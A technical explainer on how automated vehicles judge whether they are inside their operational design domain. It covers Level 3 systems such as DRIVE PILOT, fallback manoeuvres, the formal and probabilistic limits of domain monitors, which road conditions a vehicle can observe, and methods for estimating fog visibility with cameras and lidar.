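# How automated vehicles detect whether they are inside their operational design domain

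## What an operational design domain is and what happens at its edge

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to operate. It usually covers the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed and the surrounding traffic. A company tests its system under those conditions, argues to a regulator that the system drives safely under them, and receives permission to use it there. This arrangement works only if the vehicle can detect, while moving, whether the conditions still hold. A part of the system called the domain monitor estimates domain membership, meaning whether the present conditions satisfy every limit in the ODD.

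Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the human is still the driver and must supervise constantly. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task while active. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system never needs a human to take over, but it works only under limited conditions. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

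The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for domain monitoring. A driver supervising a Level 2 system sees fog and can switch the system off. In a Level 3 car, she may be watching a film, so the system has to detect the fog.

### A highway system and its limits

DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, is a good running example because its limits are public and narrow. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) restricts it to divided highways with machine-detectable lane markings and no intersections, tunnels, toll booths or traffic lights, in medium to dense traffic and fair weather. Parts of the text date from 2019, when the company was still testing the system, so details may differ from the cars it sold. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) permitted the system only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and excluded construction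 zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Mercedes-Benz later won approval in Germany for speeds up to 95 km/h.

The example is already partly out of date. WardsAuto, a trade publication, reports that in the United States Mercedes-Benz is giving the facelifted 2026 S-Class a driver-assistance system instead of an updated DRIVE PILOT, while the company develops a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour.

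Before DRIVE PILOT becomes available, it checks its own condition, the route and the environment. When the driver switches it on, the driver becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user, who is free to do other things but not to sleep or leave the seat. While driving, the system keeps checking for approaching ODD limits and technical faults. If it detects either, it asks the user to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the user does not respond in time, it slows the car to a stop with the hazard lamps on, calls for help and unlocks the doors.

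That sequence is a fallback, the response when a system cannot continue normally. J3016 names two triggers for it, a system failure that affects driving performance and an exit from the ODD, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles. The fallback aims to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 describes as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

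Sources do not use these terms consistently. Mercedes-Benz calls its automatic stop "failure mitigation" and leaves it to the human to reach a minimal risk condition, for instance by steering onto the shoulder. J3016 also gives stopping in the lane as an example of failure mitigation, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. However, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres covers in-lane stops (ISO, 2024).

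Stopping can be dangerous. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times. Brettin and colleagues conclude that a manoeuvre carried out without any analysis of the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk".

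### The written limits, the conditions now and the real capability

People use "ODD" loosely for several things, and the differences matter for monitoring. ISO (2023), in its standard 34503 on describing ODDs, treats the ODD as a specification of the conditions the ADS should be able to handle. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment are the current operational domain. ASAM, a standards body for automotive development and testing, lists confusing the ODD with the real world as a common misuse. If the ODD excludes icy roads and the road ices over, the vehicle has left the ODD, but the ODD itself has not changed.

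Nobody knows completely what conditions a system can handle, because testing only samples them. If the ODD's written limits are tighter than the system's real capability, the vehicle stops driving itself in conditions it could have managed, which is mostly an inconvenience. If the limits are looser, the vehicle can crash while inside its ODD, and even a perfect domain monitor would not detect a problem. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes it a requirement for deployment that engineers have methods to tell a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong. Capability can also change during a trip. If a sensor fault shortens the distance at which a car can detect obstacles, the car may still be fit to drive, but only in part of its original ODD.

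*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) uses the term differently, treating the ODD as an inherent property of any computing system, whether or not anyone has written it down. This usage is reasonable for software that learns, because its designers may be unable to state its limits in advance. It is less useful for monitoring, because a vehicle can't check conditions such as the weather against limits that are unknown.

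No practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet, as ASAM accepts. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), Ali Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center considers a vehicle that cannot measure smoke. Under what he calls the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification omits may take any value. If the specification omits smoke, the vehicle therefore counts as inside its ODD in smoke of any thickness. A stricter convention could exclude whatever the specification omits, but the vehicle would then need some way to notice smoke.

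An ODD can be defined for the whole system or for the input to a learned component. At the system level, it limits conditions such as speed, position and weather. A learned component such as a camera-based detector receives pixels, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, raises the question of which level its ODD belongs at. This question already arises in aircraft certification, because Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, has adapted the ODD for individual machine-learning components. The two definitions can give different results, since a detector may receive a strange image in ordinary weather or an ordinary-looking one when the road is covered in ice.

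### Membership, stated formally

Write $x$ for the true state of the world around the vehicle, and $D$ for the set of states that satisfy every limit in the ODD. The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when

$$x \in D.$$

Shakeri shows how to build $D$ from a written specification. The method starts with a list of the relevant attributes, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed, and the values each can take. Every combination of values is one possible state. Each limit in the specification becomes a statement comparing an attribute with a value: road type = motorway, pedestrians present = false, speed < 60 km/h. $D$ is the set of states in which every statement is true.

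One limit can depend on another. A draft of ISO 34503 gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain (ISO, 2022). At 60 km/h, that system will misjudge whether it is inside its ODD if it misjudges whether it is raining, even if its speedometer is perfect. A limit can also involve time, such as a maximum of two minutes of heavy rainfall. Limits should be precise enough to check. If a system can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 millimetres per hour, the draft requires the ODD to specify rain at that level of detail. California's announcement of the DRIVE PILOT permit, by contrast, does not give a numerical threshold for "heavy" fog.

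The difficulty is that the vehicle never has $x$. It has measurements $y$: camera images, radar and lidar returns, wheel speeds, a satellite position. These depend on $x$, but also on noise and on the condition of the sensors. A domain monitor has to work from $y$ to a verdict about $x$, or better, to a probability,

$$P(x \in D \mid y).$$

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the current conditions, as measured by the vehicle's sensors, satisfy the ODD specification. He proves that passing this check is equivalent to being inside the ODD, but this holds for measured values only insofar as the measurements are accurate. He leaves measurement error to later work and notes that measurement techniques remain largely unstandardised. ISO 34503 does not address this either, since its scope expressly excludes monitoring requirements for ODD attributes.

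The system also needs to predict when the vehicle will leave its ODD, because handing over control takes time. The ISO draft calls for forecasting an approaching boundary with a sufficient time buffer. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) calculates the probability, given all the data so far, that the ODD variables will lie outside the permitted set $k$ steps from now. The system issues a warning when that probability passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. The model treats the ODD variables as observable, with hidden quantities underlying them. This suits position and speed, but with ice or fog the ODD variable may itself be hidden, and the forecast then starts from an estimate that could already be wrong.

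### Why the vehicle must check, and four ways the check can come out

Evidence for the safety of an ADS is conditional. Test drives and simulations inside the ODD support a claim of the form "if $x \in D$, the risk of harm is acceptably low". The risk people actually face has another term in it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid x \in D)\,P(x \in D) + P(\text{harm} \mid x \notin D)\,P(x \notin D).$$

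In a hypothetical case, if a vehicle spends 1% of its driving time outside its ODD, and an hour there is 50 times as dangerous as an hour inside, about a third of the harm it causes comes from that 1%. Further testing inside the ODD would not reveal this harm. Excluding a condition from the ODD lowers the risk only if the vehicle stops normal driving when that condition arises. The rest of the safety argument depends on the assumption that $x$ lies in $D$, so that assumption needs checking on the road.

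The check can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | Monitor estimates "inside" | Monitor estimates "outside" |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions are inside the ODD** | Normal driving, which the safety evidence covers | False alarm: a needless takeover request, and perhaps a needless stop in traffic |
| **Conditions are outside the ODD** | Missed exit: the vehicle drives on without evidence that it can do so safely, and nobody has a warning | Detected exit: fallback begins, with a risk that depends on how early the detection came |

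The worst outcome is a missed exit, in which the vehicle leaves its operational design domain and the monitor does not detect it. Every protection that depends on the monitor then stays inactive. With DRIVE PILOT, for example, the fallback-ready user keeps watching her film because the system has not alerted her. A missed exit does not always end in a crash, because the system may be more capable than its written limits, or the fog that put it outside them may lift.

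Tuning a monitor until it never misses an exit from the domain produces more false alarms. Each alarm interrupts a person, and an unanswered one leaves a car standing on a highway. Alarms also have a commercial cost. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series, and that limited usefulness and regular deactivation left Level 3 short of what customers expected. Those deactivations presumably include many correct ones, since a system limited to good weather has to switch off often, but correct and false ones feel much the same to the person in the seat.

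Leaving the ODD is risky even when the system detects the exit, because the fallback then begins in conditions the system was not designed for. A car that stops in its lane in dense fog, for example, is hard for the next driver to see. Detecting the boundary before crossing it is therefore much more useful than detecting it afterward. According to Brettin and colleagues, J3016 allows for an ADS operating briefly outside its ODD when the environment changes quickly, as when lane lines become obscured. DRIVE PILOT bridges a short loss of lane markings with stored map geometry and requests a takeover only if the loss continues.

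### Fog limits the domain and degrades the sensors that detect it

Some limits are easy to check with the right equipment. DRIVE PILOT confirms that it is on an approved road by using high-precision satellite positioning and by matching signs, poles and guardrails against a stored map. Fog that hides the guardrails does not affect the satellite signal.

Heavy fog is outside the ODD, but it is hard to detect because it degrades the cameras and other optical sensors that a vehicle largely relies on for this. The vehicle also uses these sensors to find the lane and the car in front, so fog detection becomes less reliable when it is most needed.

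According to Mercedes-Benz, DRIVE PILOT detects bad weather with several dedicated sensors and by continuously monitoring its sensors' performance for signs that the environment is interfering with perception. The California permit also defines the domain partly by the system's performance, since besides fog and rain it excludes "weather conditions that are determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT". To determine whether it is inside that limit, the vehicle must assess how well it is perceiving, and much of the information for that assessment comes from its own perception.

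Poor perception performance is itself evidence about driving conditions. When a camera loses lane markings it could detect a minute ago, that is a usable sign of fog, even though nothing has measured the fog directly. This method works as long as perception fails visibly, but some failures leave no sign in the output. For example, the list of detected vehicles is empty when the road is clear and has no traffic, and it can also be empty when fog hides the traffic on a busy road. If the rest of $y$ is also the same in both cases, no calculation on $y$ can tell them apart.

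## Which conditions a vehicle can observe while driving

A car can measure its speed far more reliably than fog, but an ODD can set limits on both.

Two related standards list the attributes an ODD can contain. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, drew up the older list for the British Standards Institution (BSI), which published it as PAS 1883. That list contributed to the other standard, ISO 34503. BSI's operational design domain implementation guide (2025) has since replaced the 2020 text and omits the material that ISO 34503 superseded. Both lists have three main categories: scenery (fixed things such as roads, junctions and tunnels), environmental conditions (including weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

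The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 sets numerical thresholds for many of these conditions. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux.

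A cheap light sensor can distinguish 1 lux from 2,000. The snow bands are much harder to apply because they depend on "human-inferred visibility", and an automated car may have no human observer. For fog, Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam from a specified lamp loses 95% of its luminous flux. This definition is exact, but ordinary cars lack the lamp and distant receiver needed to apply it directly.

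Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires a rain limit to specify the period and area over which rainfall is averaged. One of his examples is the average at a rain gauge over a minute. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.8 km in that minute, so it averages rainfall along a stretch of road, while the gauge averages it at one point. Their readings for the same shower can differ even when both work correctly. Shakeri's formal model allows for variation in rain by giving attributes a separate set of values for each time and place.

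### States that no algorithm can tell apart

Khastgir reproduces the ODD of the Capri project, an off-road vehicle trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The project's ODD checklist permits "small depths only" of standing water, without defining "small" numerically, and excludes flooded ground. A prose version of the same ODD omits the depth condition. PAS 1883 distinguishes flooding from standing water by cause. A road floods when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, whereas standing water tends to collect in a depression. From a vehicle, either can look like a flat, shiny surface.

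Suppose that a shallow sheet of water and a deep one produce the same camera images and the same radar and lidar returns. Call the shallow case $x_1$, which is inside the ODD, and the deep case $x_2$, which is outside. With $p(y \mid x)$ as the probability of the measurements so far, $y$, in state $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the water is deep:

$$\frac{P(x_2 \mid y)}{P(x_1 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid x_2)}{p(y \mid x_1)} \cdot \frac{P(x_2)}{P(x_1)}.$$

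If each possible recording is as likely in one state as in the other, the first fraction on the right equals 1. The recording then leaves the odds unchanged, and the vehicle's only information about deep water is how common it is on roads like this one.

A domain monitor computes its output from $y$, so it will raise the alarm equally often in both states. If it detects 90% of the deep floods, it also stops the car for 90% of the harmless puddles. Another sensor might make it possible to distinguish the two states, but a better algorithm using the same $y$ cannot.

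Usually the recordings from two states overlap without being identical. For any monitor, however clever,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid x_1) + P(\text{no alarm} \mid x_2) \ge 1 - d,$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of recordings. It equals 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. With $d = 0.3$, the false-alarm rate and the missed-exit rate add up to at least 0.7, and tuning the monitor only trades one for the other.

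To detect whether it is inside its operational design domain (ODD), a vehicle needs to distinguish two conditions only when one is inside the ODD and the other is outside. For example, a car whose ODD ends at 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour does not need to tell 20 millimetres per hour from 30, because both are outside the ODD.

A vehicle can also distinguish conditions that look alike at first by observing them for longer. PAS 1883 lists mirages as a road-surface condition, and the Capri ODD permits them. A mirage can look like water in a single image, but it recedes as the car approaches, while a puddle stays where it is. A few more seconds of images may be enough to tell them apart, if the car has time to collect them.

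For domain monitoring, a condition is observable if the vehicle can work out its value from the available measurements accurately enough and early enough to act. A condition can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

### Accuracy near the limit

The Capri ODD permits rain up to 10 millimetres per hour. Suppose a vehicle estimates rainfall with normally distributed errors, no bias and a standard deviation of 3 millimetres per hour. When the true rate is 12, the estimate falls below 10 about one time in four, and the vehicle keeps driving even though it is outside its ODD.

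The designer can lower the alarm threshold to allow for the error. If $L$ is the limit and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the threshold becomes

$$t = L - z\sigma,$$

where $z$ depends on how many exits the designer is willing to miss. Detecting 99.9% of cases right at the limit requires $z \approx 3.1$, which puts the threshold at about 0.7 millimetres per hour. The vehicle would stop driving in drizzle. The same calculation for a 60 km/h speed limit, with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h, gives a threshold of about 58.5 km/h, which costs almost nothing.

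Averaging several readings reduces random error but delays the result. It does not correct a sensor that consistently reads low in fine rain. A monitor that outputs only the name of a rainfall band cannot check the Capri limit of 10 millimetres per hour, because that value lies inside the "heavy" band.

### Warning time before the limit

Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, towards a fog bank that its sensors recognise at 80 m. Its warning time is

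$$T = \frac{80\ \text{m}}{30\ \text{m/s}} \approx 2.7\ \text{s}.$$

A car travelling at 108 km/h that detects fog 80 m ahead has about 2.2 seconds left before entering it if the software takes half a second to confirm the detection. Handing over to a person who needs ten seconds would require detecting the fog 300 m ahead, so even a perfectly accurate measurement at 80 m comes too late for an orderly handover. If the car brakes at a firm 4 m/s² for the whole 80 m, it still enters the fog at about 58 km/h.

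Warning time depends on speed as well as on the sensor. At the 40 miles per hour that California allowed DRIVE PILOT, the same 80 m gives 4.5 seconds of warning, and at the 95 km/h approved in Germany it gives 3 seconds. Raising the permitted speed therefore makes some of the other limits harder to monitor, even if those limits don't change.

A vehicle can predict some exits from its operational design domain without sensing distant conditions. It can calculate the time of sunset hours ahead from the date, the current time and its position. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* gives the example of forecasting a vehicle's location from its current position, speed and acceleration.

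### From the speedometer to the flooded road

Attributes fall into five rough classes by how a vehicle can learn their values. The easiest class is direct measurement, which includes speed, clock time and position. Position is slightly less direct, since a satellite receiver calculates it from signal timing, but the calculation is well understood and the vehicle can check the result against its wheel sensors and map. Tall buildings or dense foliage can still disrupt reception, and Khastgir includes such places among the attributes as "interference zones".

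A vehicle has to infer visibility and rainfall from sensor readings using a model. A camera records brightness, and software estimates visibility from how contrast fades with distance. A typical rain sensor measures how drops on a small patch of windscreen disturb a beam of light, and software converts that measurement into a rainfall rate. If the conversion relies on a false assumption, such as that the glass is clean, the result can be wrong but still look normal.

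A car can gauge road friction mainly when it brakes, accelerates or steers. At a steady speed on a straight road, it uses very little of the available grip, so its wheel speeds can be nearly the same on dry asphalt and ice. Hard braking makes the difference measurable, but it uses grip that the car may need and tests only the road already under the tyres.

Other conditions are out of view. A truck can hide a traffic queue, and a bend can hide an icy bridge. The car's sensors might measure these well enough at closer range, but by then there may be no warning time left.

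The depth of water ahead is in the hardest class of conditions, those that ordinary on-board sensors cannot measure at all. Getting closer does not help much, because a camera captures only the surface of muddy water at any distance. The car could measure the depth by driving in, but the limit on water depth should prevent it from doing so.

The table applies these classes to ten attributes. The errors are rough magnitudes for typical equipment in working order, and products vary.

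| Attribute | Usual sensor | Class | Typical error | What impairs the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | Wheel-speed sensors, satellite receiver | Direct | About 1% | Wheel slip, wrong tyre size |
| Clock time | Internal clock, satellite signal | Direct | Well under a second | Very little |
| Position and road type | Satellite receiver, map, camera or lidar | Direct | Metres from satellites alone, decimetres or better with corrections and map matching | Tall buildings, tunnels, outdated maps |
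| Ambient light | Light sensor, camera exposure | Direct | Tens of per cent, small beside the width of the bands | Local shadow, oncoming headlamps |
| Rainfall rate | Windscreen sensor, camera | Inferred | Often a factor of two | Spray, wipers, unusual drop sizes |
| Visibility in fog | Camera, lidar | Inferred | Tens of per cent, worse at night | Dirty optics, no distant objects to compare |
| Nearby traffic density | Radar, camera, lidar | Inferred; partly out of view | A few vehicles in clear view, unknown behind obstructions | Large vehicles, bends, fog |
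| Friction under the tyres | Wheel speeds, accelerometers | Revealed by acting | Moderate in hard braking, very large in gentle driving | Too little braking or steering |
| Ice ahead | Camera, infrared sensor | Out of view until close | No dependable general figure | Distance, darkness, thin clear ice |
| Depth of water ahead | None in ordinary use | Not available on board | Unbounded | Reflections, opaque water |

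An attribute's class depends on the vehicle's equipment and on how the limit is worded. "No rain" is easier to check than "less than 10 millimetres per hour", because a single wet reading is enough to show that the limit has been broken. "No ice under the tyres" and "no ice within 200 m" need different evidence.

### Whether an ODD should contain only limits the vehicle can check

A limit does not stop a vehicle from driving if the vehicle can't check it. This suggests that an ODD should contain only limits that the vehicle can check. Existing standards come close to this rule. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, and definitions that let the ADS determine whether it is still inside its ODD. ASAM's concept for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, calls for measurable and verifiable attributes and requires units for every quantity that has them. The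 language must classify every situation, including uncertain ones, as inside or outside the ODD. ASAM released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025), and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a Volkswagen engineer has described how the group's MOIA America affiliate implements it.

Some quantities can be measured objectively, but not from a moving car. One of ASAM's sample definitions counts rain as heavy when it exceeds 5 millimetres per hour and the drops exceed 1 millimetre in diameter. A weather station with the right instrument can check both, but an ordinary windscreen sensor does not measure drop size. The written ODD may also set a sharp limit, such as 10 millimetres of rain per hour, when the vehicle can only estimate the probability that the rain is within it. ASAM's concept includes optional qualifiers for uncertainty.

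Not every ODD limit needs a sensor. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, is incomplete without assurance that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. The paper proposes four strategies for providing this assurance, and FFI's *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), from a Swedish vehicle-research programme, summarises them. Designers can build a limit into the feature, such as a maximum speed of 60 km/h, the system can check a condition before it accepts a trip, designers can define a condition statically, or the vehicle can measure it with sensors while driving. Only the last strategy depends on the vehicle's ability to observe the condition en route.

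Designers can have limits that sensors handle badly checked before departure. For example, an operator can leave flood-prone underpasses off the permitted map or refuse trips when the forecast includes frost. These checks go out of date, so they may be good enough for a ten-minute shuttle ride but are much weaker for a truck that will cross a mountain pass six hours later.

Designers can also replace a limit with a proxy, for example by requiring an air temperature above 4°C instead of a minimum level of grip. If $D$ is the set of states that satisfy the original limit and $D'$ the set that satisfy the proxy, the substitution is safe when

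$$D' \subseteq D,$$

so that no state passes the proxy and fails the original. Air temperature does not meet this condition. A road surface can be colder than the air above it on a clear night, and oil, mud or wet leaves reduce grip in any season. A higher temperature threshold would deal with some of the ice, but it would also take the service off the road on cold, dry days, and it would do nothing about the oil.

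Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) proposes describing weather either by physical properties, such as droplet size and intensity, or by its effects. A weather limit based on effects might require the camera to detect lane markings 60 m ahead, which the car can check continuously without knowing the rainfall rate. However, a regulator would struggle to compare such a limit with weather records. The limit also covers only conditions that affect lane detection, so it could miss ice on a road where the markings are still visible.

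All of these methods change the specification or how it is checked, but they do not remove hazards from the road. Suppose a developer deletes "no ice" from an ODD because the car cannot detect ice. Under the permissive assumption, where an omitted attribute may take any value, icy roads now count as inside the ODD. The number of missed ODD exits falls, perhaps to zero, but the number of crashes stays the same. Crashes on ice now happen inside the ODD, so the developer's safety evidence must cover driving on ice. Vague wording has a similar effect. Under PAS 1883, a broad attribute includes all its sub-attributes, so an ODD that simply permits "rainfall" also permits a cloudburst.

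*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives attributes from hazards. Its method traces the causes of each hazard, partly with fault trees, diagrams that work backward from a failure to the events that could produce it. The method then gives each resulting attribute a unit and a constraint. A method like this may well produce a limit that the car cannot check, which is useful because it identifies a hazard that needs another safeguard.

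Starting from hazards does not guarantee a complete list either. Very detailed descriptions can also become intractable, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot specify the operational domain well. Some conditions that cause errors in a camera-based detector may therefore not be on any list.

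The rule is a sound test of how a limit is written, but a poor way to decide which hazards matter. If deep water can disable the car, "no deep water" belongs in the safety analysis even if the car can't measure the depth. In that case, the developer has to keep the car away from roads that flood or get the depth from another source, such as a gauge in the underpass.

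## Measuring visibility, precipitation and traffic density from the vehicle

Among the conditions that a vehicle has to infer, visibility in fog has the best-understood physics.

### How fog removes contrast

Fog consists of small water droplets that scatter light. In uniform fog, each metre of the path scatters the same fraction of the remaining light. If $\beta$ is the rate of loss per metre, called the extinction coefficient, the share of light that crosses a distance $d$ unscattered is

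$$t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

The droplets also scatter daylight into the camera from other directions. This extra light, called airlight, forms a pale veil that thickens with distance. If $L_0$ is an object's brightness without fog and $L_\infty$ is the brightness of the foggy horizon, the camera receives

$$L = L_0 t + L_\infty (1 - t).$$

The object's contrast against the horizon is $(L - L_\infty)/L_\infty$. Substituting for $L$ gives

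$$C = \frac{L_0 - L_\infty}{L_\infty}\, e^{-\beta d} = C_0 e^{-\beta d},$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast without fog. The meteorological optical range, $V$, is the distance at which 5% remains, so $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ and

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}.$$

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of at least 0.003 per metre, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

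In fog with a visual range of 100 m, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, so an object 60 m away keeps $e^{-1.8}$, or about 17%, of its contrast. Fog weakens the signal of a lidar more, because a lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and that light crosses the fog twice. If $\beta$ is the same at the laser's wavelength, the echo from an object 60 m away has $e^{-3.6}$, or about 3%, of the strength it would have in clear air.

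Lane markings lose contrast faster than this because their background is dark asphalt, and the airlight brightens both. If the asphalt is 30% as bright as the horizon, a marking keeps only about 6% of its contrast at 60 m, according to the same equations.

Some papers, such as *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), define visibility by a 2% threshold, which gives $V = 3.912/\beta$. By that definition, visibility in this example's fog is 130 m instead of 100 m, so an ODD limit on visibility should specify its threshold.

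### Why the limit depends on speed

A car that detects a stationary obstacle at distance $R$ can stop in time if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ the delay before braking and $a$ the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², stopping within 100 m allows about 114 km/h. This assumes that the car detects the obstacle at the full 100 m, where only 5% of the contrast remains. If its software needs 17%, it detects the obstacle at 60 m and the highest safe speed falls to 86 km/h.

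Under the same assumptions, a car needs about 36 m to stop from DRIVE PILOT's Californian speed limit of 40 miles per hour and 71 m from its German limit of 95 km/h. A detection range of 60 m is therefore enough at 40 miles per hour but too short at 95 km/h. A wet road would lengthen both stopping distances.

### Estimating visibility with cameras

To find $\beta$, software needs the brightness of similar surfaces at several known distances. In 2006, Nicolas Hautière and colleagues published the founding method for a single camera on a moving car, which uses the road as the surface. On a flat road, each row of the image corresponds to a known distance, and in daytime fog the rows brighten from the dark asphalt near the car to the pale horizon. According to the equations above, the brightness changes most steeply from row to row where $\beta d = 2$. If that row corresponds to 67 m, $\beta$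 is 0.03 and the meteorological range is 100 m.

The image must show both the sky and a flat, uniform road. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) describes these conditions as very restrictive. A truck ahead or a patch of new asphalt can violate them.

A stereo pair of cameras can estimate visibility by triangulating the distance to the farthest surface that still has detectable contrast. Hautière, Labayrade and Aubert used such a pair in *Estimation of the Visibility Distance by Stereovision*, and treated visibility as the operating range of the vehicle's sensors. However, if nothing with any contrast stands beyond 50 m, the pair can establish only that visibility is at least 50 m.

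Ding and colleagues avoid needing a uniform road by tracking individual landmarks as the car approaches them. Their software builds a local three-dimensional map from a sequence of stereo images and records how each landmark's brightness changes with distance. It then fits $\beta$, the airlight and the landmarks' true brightnesses together, because an error in the airlight would otherwise carry over into $\beta$. It updates the estimate after at least five metres of travel, so it can detect fog thickening along the road.

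They tested the method on three sets of computer-generated fog with visibility from 30 to 80 m. The typical (root-mean-square) error in $\beta$ was between 9% and 21%, compared with 66% to 84% for an earlier method and 17% to 28% for their improved version of it. Even a 21% error matters near a limit, because in fog with a true range of 80 m, a $\beta$ that is 21% too low gives a range of 101 m, which would satisfy a 100 m limit.

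The researchers made the artificial fog with the same equation that their software fits, so real fog may well produce larger errors. They also drove through real fog and recorded more than 34,000 pairs of images. The software separated thin fog from thick better than the alternatives, but they could not calculate its error because they did not know the true $\beta$ along the road. Real driving datasets rarely include measured visibility, which is partly why *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) relies on synthetic fog.

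The method also needs landmarks whose distance from the car changes. Its airlight estimates got worse in countryside with few distinct features and when nearby vehicles moved at about the car's own speed, as they do on a busy highway. In one simulated town at 30 m visibility, the mapping software lost track of the scene, so the method produced no estimate in the densest fog.

The methods above are for daytime. *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* explains that fog looks different at night and that cameras need other methods to detect it. Much of the airlight at night comes from headlamps and street lamps, and its strength depends on where they are.

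Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, measured how the angle of lighting affects what a camera sees in fog. They photographed a black-and-white target in a fog chamber while moving a lamp from straight ahead to 85° off to the side, and measured the meteorological optical range (MOR) separately with a laser. When the lamp was near the camera's axis, roughly where a car's headlamps are, the fog glowed and washed out the target. When the MOR was below about 40 m, the target's contrast at the same MOR varied with the lamp angle and was generally best between 30° and 65°. The target was only a metre from the camera, so the 40 m figure does not transfer to a road. The dependence on lighting probably does, so a camera could detect different things on two streets with identical fog but different lighting.

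### Estimating visibility with lidar

Fog removes a lidar's distant echoes first. In *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of recorded drives, an average clear-weather scan has 62,862 points, of which about 8,000 (12.66%) are more than 40 m away. An average scan in fog has 41,377 points, of which about 1,400 (3.28%) are beyond 40 m.

A simple count of distant points is a poor measure of fog because it also depends on the car's surroundings. An open field, for example, returns few distant points even on a clear day. In the same dataset, the share of points beyond 40 m is higher in rain (14.25%) than in clear weather, presumably because the rainy drives passed through different scenes.

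Fog also produces its own echoes. If the fog's echo is stronger than the weakened echo from a car, the lidar reports a point in the fog and misses the car. *FogDrive* (2026) includes this effect in its simulated data. Some newer lidars record the whole returning signal instead of a single point, so software can search for a weak echo behind the fog's. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 real frames of these full signals, so far only with artificial fog and nearby vehicles.

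Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, uses the fog's own echoes to measure it. Software first separates fog points from solid objects, and the method keeps only the fog points between 0.5 and 3 m from the sensor. In Lee's model their intensity $I$ at distance $r$ obeys

$$\ln I(r) = c - 2\beta r,$$

so a straight line through the data has a slope of $-2\beta$. On two recordings in heavy fog on a test track, this gave a $\beta$ of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which Lee converts to a detection range of about 17 to 19 m. The conversion uses 3.912, which the paper attributes to the 5% threshold, but that constant belongs to the 2% threshold. The 5% threshold would give about 14 m.

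In the main test, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle in six fog scenarios, and object-detection software first found the vehicle at distances between 27 and 47 m. A statistical model predicted that distance with an average error of 1.99 m, 58% lower than that of a baseline that used no lidar features. The model needed four features to do this, including the number of fog points and how well the straight line fitted, and with $\beta$ alone it was barely more accurate than the baseline. The test therefore supports predicting detection range from fog echoes, but provides little evidence for the simple formula.

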